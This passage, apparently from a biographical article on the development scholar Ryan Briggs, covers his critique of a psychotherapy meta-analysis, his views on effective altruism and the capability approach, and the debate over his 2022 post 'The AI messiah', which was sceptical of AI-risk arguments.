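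Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, made the plots from 30 studies in the institute's spreadsheet. The funnel was strongly lopsided, and many results were only just significant. McGuire then posted plots from cleaner data, which showed the same problem, whereas the plot for cash transfers, the institute's benchmark, was almost symmetrical. He said he had no good excuse for omitting the analysis. Briggs thought the trend line implied that a perfectly precise study would find an effect of about zero. McGuire calculated 0.26 standard deviations, about half the original estimate, and Briggs conceded that he had only judged the line by eye.

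McGuire next tried six standard corrections in 42 analyses and reported that, on average, they left therapy's advantage over cash unchanged. Lewis thought this could not be right, since the lopsided evidence should need the larger correction. He found a coding error and an inconsistent baseline. With both fixed, the corrections reduced therapy's advantage by about 15% on average, or by about a third if McGuire also counted the effect of removing outliers and giving small studies less weight. Briggs defended fixed-effect averaging, which gives small studies less weight and produces the same averages as the main method in his power study. He disclosed that he had a paper under review with two of the economists he cited in support of fixed-effect averaging.

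Lewis called on the institute to withdraw the recommendation. The institute kept it, but McGuire gave a full reanalysis higher priority. That reanalysis, *Talking through depression* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2023), covered 74 trials and included a 36% discount for publication bias. Lewis was one of its reviewers. The institute's estimate of StrongMinds' cost-effectiveness fell from 8 times that of cash transfers to 3.7 times, partly because of the discount and partly because the institute now expected smaller benefits for recipients' families and weaker results from StrongMinds itself.

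The Happier Lives Institute's next update, *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024), put the figure at 5.3 and kept StrongMinds among the institute's best charities, but rated the evidence "low to moderate". The only randomised trial involving StrongMinds had found very small effects, and on that trial alone the charity would do slightly worse than cash. The institute gave the trial a weight of 20% because it was a pilot with adolescents, the facilitators were inexperienced, and 44% of participants attended no sessions. The recommendation therefore still rests mainly on wider psychotherapy research, about which the funnel plot had raised doubts.

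## Effective altruism and the 2022 argument about AI risk

Briggs was part of the effective altruism movement when he criticised the StrongMinds analysis. He came to the movement through the philosopher Peter Singer, whose best-known example he read early in high school. Singer imagines someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Most people think the passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer argues that people in rich countries are in much the same position with respect to people dying of poverty far away. Briggs said on In Pursuit of Development that he had never fully recovered from the example. He now gives regularly to charities that provide bed nets and incentives for childhood vaccination, and gives a growing share of his income.

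Briggs rejects the most demanding version of effective altruism. People often describe effective altruists as trying to do as much good as they can, but he said he knew nobody who did this, not even Singer. He thinks people may put those close to them first, so long as they accept that they owe strangers something and think hard about how much good their donations do. He said the impossible standard also causes needless anguish, and that some members of the movement worry about whether they may buy an ice cream.

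Some critics say that donors who buy bed nets are only maintaining an unjust global order. Briggs sees some merit in this criticism, but he thinks outsiders have a poor record of reforming other countries' institutions. He would rather they paid for specific things with fairly well-understood effects and left institutional change to each country's citizens, who know the country and have to live with the results.

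### What development professors know about the movement

Briggs suspected that professors of international development agreed with effective altruists without knowing much about them. With a grant from the movement's infrastructure fund, he emailed about 2,500 people in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, and 351 took his survey. Only 87 of them, about a quarter, said they knew enough about effective altruism to discuss it with a friend.

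Even those 87 did badly on two questions about charity. When Briggs asked how many times more cost-effective the best charity is than a typical one, their median answer was 4; he took the right answer to be about 100. When he asked for the smallest donation that could be expected to save a child's life, their median answer was $72.50; GiveWell's benchmark was about $5,000. The other professors' median answers were 3 and $58.50.

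The professors' values were closer to the movement's. Almost 80% agreed that people should care equally about everyone's wellbeing and not favour those close to them, a stricter principle than Briggs holds. The vast majority also agreed that donors should consider how much good they do, not just whether they do any.

The evidence of agreement is weaker than the evidence of ignorance. Only about one in seven of the people Briggs emailed replied, and people can agree with a principle in a survey without having to act on it. The question about saving a child is also flawed, because some people may picture a child starving in front of them who needs only a cheap meal. Briggs accepted that the question had flaws but kept it because other researchers had already asked it of the public and experts.

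The professors thought that students began their courses too optimistic about development and that a substantial minority finished too pessimistic. Briggs proposed using effective altruism in teaching as an antidote. *Beliefs, Values, and Practices in Development Studies* (Briggs 2024) covers students as well as professors in the same three countries. Briggs and Sumner separately surveyed about 300 academics in more than 30 countries for *The Disciplinary Roots of Disagreement in Development Studies*. One topic was whether the field should transform underlying structures or solve problems within existing systems, which is close to the dispute about bed nets.

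### The case for capabilities

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs also urged effective altruists to adopt the capability approach, an idea from development studies. It is the economist Amartya Sen's view that welfare consists in what people have a real option to do and be. Sen calls the things people do or are "functionings" and the real options open to them "capabilities". For example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting has the capability to eat.

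Freedom also depends on which options a person can combine. A woman who can have either children or a job is less free than one who can have both. Briggs therefore proposed that altruists expand the sets of capabilities open to people, giving more weight to the sets they value more. Sen uses capabilities to compare how well off people are and does not say that anyone should maximise them. Briggs added a note to the post acknowledging this after a reader pointed it out.

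He argued partly that options matter even when people do not take them. Suppose two girls want to become doctors and both do, but the first had parents who would have allowed nothing else. A theory that counts only satisfied preferences treats the girls as equally well off, but Briggs thinks the second was better off. He made a similar point against measuring happiness. American women in the 1970s reported being happier than men, but he doubts that this was a reason to help men first, because women lacked many important freedoms.

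Happiness can also be raised in the wrong way. If women are unhappy because they cannot vote, a government could give them the vote or persuade them to stop caring about it, but only the first expands their capabilities. Briggs extended this worry to a very powerful AI, which might maximise happiness by putting everyone on a drug drip. He thought telling it to maximise people's options would be safer, but did not claim this would solve the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

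A commenter from the Happier Lives Institute, the organisation behind the StrongMinds recommendation, called the approach deeply paternalistic because somebody has to decide which capabilities matter most. The commenter wanted to settle this with data on life satisfaction. Briggs answered that giving people options leaves them free to pursue whatever they want, while an altruist who maximises happiness has already chosen their goal for them. He favours raising poor people's incomes because a lack of money limits many of their choices. Staying alive also gives people more options, and he thinks this is a good defence of GiveWell's focus on income and lives saved.

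The reply deals with what people do once they have an option, but donors with a limited budget still have to choose which options to pay for, a point the commenter pressed. Briggs answered most fully in comments he posted as ryancbriggs, explaining that Sen would let fairly small communities set their own priorities and that surveys can partly serve the same purpose. These methods reduce the paternalism but don't remove it. Briggs conceded, for example, that the capability approach would recommend giving women the vote even if they were happy without it.

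### Longtermism's share of the movement

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many of its supporters work on AI risk, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing. Briggs told Banik that this side of effective altruism gets disproportionate attention because it is more fun to talk about than bed nets. He added that he did not consider the work useless.

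Posting as ryancbriggs, Briggs counted 962 vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the effective altruism movement. Of these, 308 were in global health and development, 161 in AI and 105 in pandemics. He had expected to find less development work. The count supports his view that development remains a major part of the movement, but it accounted for only 32% of vacancies, and jobs are an imperfect guide to spending.

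Briggs blames the false impression on what he calls the movement's vanguard, which took up longtermism while organisations such as Giving What We Can continued to lead with global health. He thinks 80,000 Hours was wrong to push longtermist philosophy so hard, because it puts some people off and most of the projects on AI and pandemics can be justified without it.

### "The AI Messiah"

On 5 May 2022 Briggs published *The AI messiah*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the case for AI safety work. It begins with a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. He says that if people are not ready, they will all die or live in hell on earth. If they have prepared properly, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy.

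Briggs then claimed that most arguments for large investments in alignment research have the same form, in which a being of enormous power may arrive soon and what people do beforehand will decide whether it saves or destroys them. He gave arguments of this form very close to zero weight, because people have made many such claims and all have so far been wrong.

Surveys of experts would not change his mind much if the experts belonged to the community making the claim or one close to it. He thought relying on them was circular, and that people who had deferred to insiders about earlier prophecies would have been wrong.

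Briggs ended the post by comparing effective altruism to a religion. Members pledge part of their income, much as believers tithe, and many follow special diets, attend large gatherings and discuss texts written by a recognised elite. He suggested that a community like that might be expected to produce a messiah. One commenter objected that the people keenest on AI alignment seemed the least interested in tithing and diets, and another that every community organisation holds gatherings. These objections weaken the explanation of where the belief came from, but not the argument from past failures.

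Briggs said that he did not mean to mock religious people or those worried about AI, and that he was not arguing about the content of the case for AI risk. In the comments he added that he found religions "kind of amazing" for having shaped behaviour over thousands of years. Still, the post goes beyond comparison, because giving the claims near-zero weight is a judgment about whether they are true, and that judgment depends on the past record being a good guide to this case.

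### Which past claims count

A reference class is a set of claims of the same kind, and the base rate is how often claims in that set have proved true. Taking the outside view means judging a claim by its base rate, while taking the inside view means judging it by its own details.

Jackson Wagner, an engineer who writes about effective altruism, agreed that predictions of a supernatural apocalypse have a bad record, but thought AI belonged in a wider reference class of warnings about sudden, enormous change. In 1942 a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, and in January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease would kill millions. An Aztec official in 1519 who dismissed news of strangers landing on the coast because the priests were always predicting disaster would have been badly wrong.

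Briggs replied that he meant claims about a god-like creature whose arrival brings heaven or ruin, depending on how people prepare. This category is narrower than all great change but broader than any one technology, and he felt it was the natural place to start. Wagner's examples show that enormous changes happen, but they do not provide a base rate because he picked warnings that came true and left out false alarms about weapons, plagues and invasions. Another commenter thought the European conquests fitted Briggs's description fairly well, but struggled to find cases in which good preparation had brought anything like heaven.

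The choice matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Updating a probability means expressing it as odds and multiplying by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the record of messianic claims gives odds of 1 to 999, and the evidence about AI is 50 times more likely if the claim is true, the new odds are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

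A record of nothing but failures does not by itself give a figure such as 1 to 999. One traditional method, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next claim a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n independent failures. The same evidence then leads to very different conclusions:

| Independent past claims, all false | Probability before the evidence | Probability after evidence 50 times likelier if true |
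|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 85% |
| 98 | 1% | 34% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 5% |

Wagner raised a doubt that affects the first column. He argued that most religions are not especially messianic and that many messianic stories in Western culture descend from Christianity. If so, hundreds of failed prophecies may amount to only a few independent ones. However, Laplace's rule treats every possible success rate as equally plausible at the start, which favors the prophecies. Someone who already thinks god-like beings are improbable would put the chance well below 10%, even after only eight failures.

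The record also can't include a prophecy of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to count it. Reasoning that allows for this is called anthropic, and Briggs has said that its "fundamentally unscientific nature" always unsettles him a little. The problem affects only half of the prophecy, because people would have noticed if heaven on earth had arrived.

### Evidence about AI and trust in one's own reasoning

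Several commenters thought the evidence about AI itself mattered much more than the past record. One asked what Briggs would think of the man in the parable if prayers to his god already worked, earned people billions of dollars and grew more effective every year. Another compared Briggs to someone who meets an incurable optimist on a sunny day and doubts that the weather is nice, when he could look up and check.

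Evidence of this kind determines the factor of 50 in the arithmetic above. The objection is therefore compatible with Briggs's method, and the disagreement is about how large the factor should be. His distrust of expert surveys can be expressed in the same way. If members of a community are about equally likely to be alarmed whether or not the danger is real, the factor for their alarm is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Working AI systems are different because they exist whatever anyone believes about them, but they are better evidence that powerful AI is possible than that it will bring either paradise or extinction.

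Briggs accepted that people had inside-view reasons for concern, but he was struck by the confidence needed to believe that the god-like figure would appear this time after failing to appear every other time. He admitted that many readers would find this unsatisfactory.

Briggs seems to have valued most a reply from Thomas, a commenter who planned a career in AI safety. Thomas argued that most people have heard so many convincing arguments that turned out to be false that they sensibly stop treating a convincing argument as strong evidence. Taken too far, he said, this habit stops people from trusting their own reasoning at all. They would have to accept a one-in-three chance that they were asleep, since people spend about a third of their lives sleeping. He thought the community working on AI risk was justified in trusting its conclusions because it reasoned more carefully than most groups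 that had predicted the end of the world.

Briggs said that Thomas had understood him well and had expressed some of his ideas better than he had. He attributed a very large part of their disagreement to how much each trusted the inside view, and said he leaned towards humility. Thomas's defence works only if the community is better at reasoning, which its members are poorly placed to judge. Thomas thought there was probably more than a 10% chance that the community's standards would become much worse within about five years. Another commenter reported that when they asked people in the movement why AI was so dangerous, one of the first answers was often that many smart people were worried. To the extent that this is typical, Briggs's charge of circularity applies to those people, but not to anyone who has examined the arguments directly.

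One commenter argued that a person could think Briggs was probably right and still support work on AI risk, because the stakes are so high and so few people work on it. The commenter found something "sleazy" about this defence but could not say what was wrong with it. The defence has some force if the risk has a 5% probability, but it is much weaker at the near-zero probability Briggs had in mind, because it then depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

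### How Briggs revised the argument

Briggs has returned to the argument in later comments. In one, he maintained that the AI story resembles messianic prophecy and called the resemblance an exceptional coincidence at the very least. He also said that a suggestion by Wagner, whom he misnamed Jason, was underrated. Wagner suggested that the danger from AI may be real, but that nobody knows how to describe something so strange, so people fall back on a Christian-influenced story they already know. On this view, they might do better to think of AI as an abstract technological or economic trend rather than as a person.

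Briggs revised his argument most clearly in a reply to a reader with a Chinese upbringing, who found the religious parallels alien and asked whether he had close friends from non-Abrahamic cultures. The reply is undated, but its place among his comments, between the StrongMinds exchange and his answers about capabilities, suggests 2023. Briggs wrote that he would now try harder to separate two ideas. The first was that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, which he believed as strongly as ever. The second was that people may make such claims because they come from cultures shaped by Abrahamic religion and express their hopes and fears about AI in that form. He did not think this justified complacency.

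In the original 2022 post, the form of the argument was a reason to give it almost no weight. After the revision, the form may be better evidence about the people telling the story than about AI, and AI could pose a serious danger even if the popular account of it is wrong. Briggs did not say how likely he thought such a danger was, or how much alignment research he would now support.

Briggs appears to have made no public statement about AI risk in 2025 or 2026. The notice for his March 2026 talk at Western University still lists effective altruism among his research interests but does not mention AI.

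AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote the post, which came out almost seven months before ChatGPT. Anyone who dismissed the warnings in 2022 because powerful AI seemed remote now has good reason to reconsider. The progress does less to support the messianic claim that AI will bring either heaven or ruin, depending on how people prepare. One would also expect rapid improvement if AI were, as Wagner suggests, a huge technological and economic change with no single moment of arrival.
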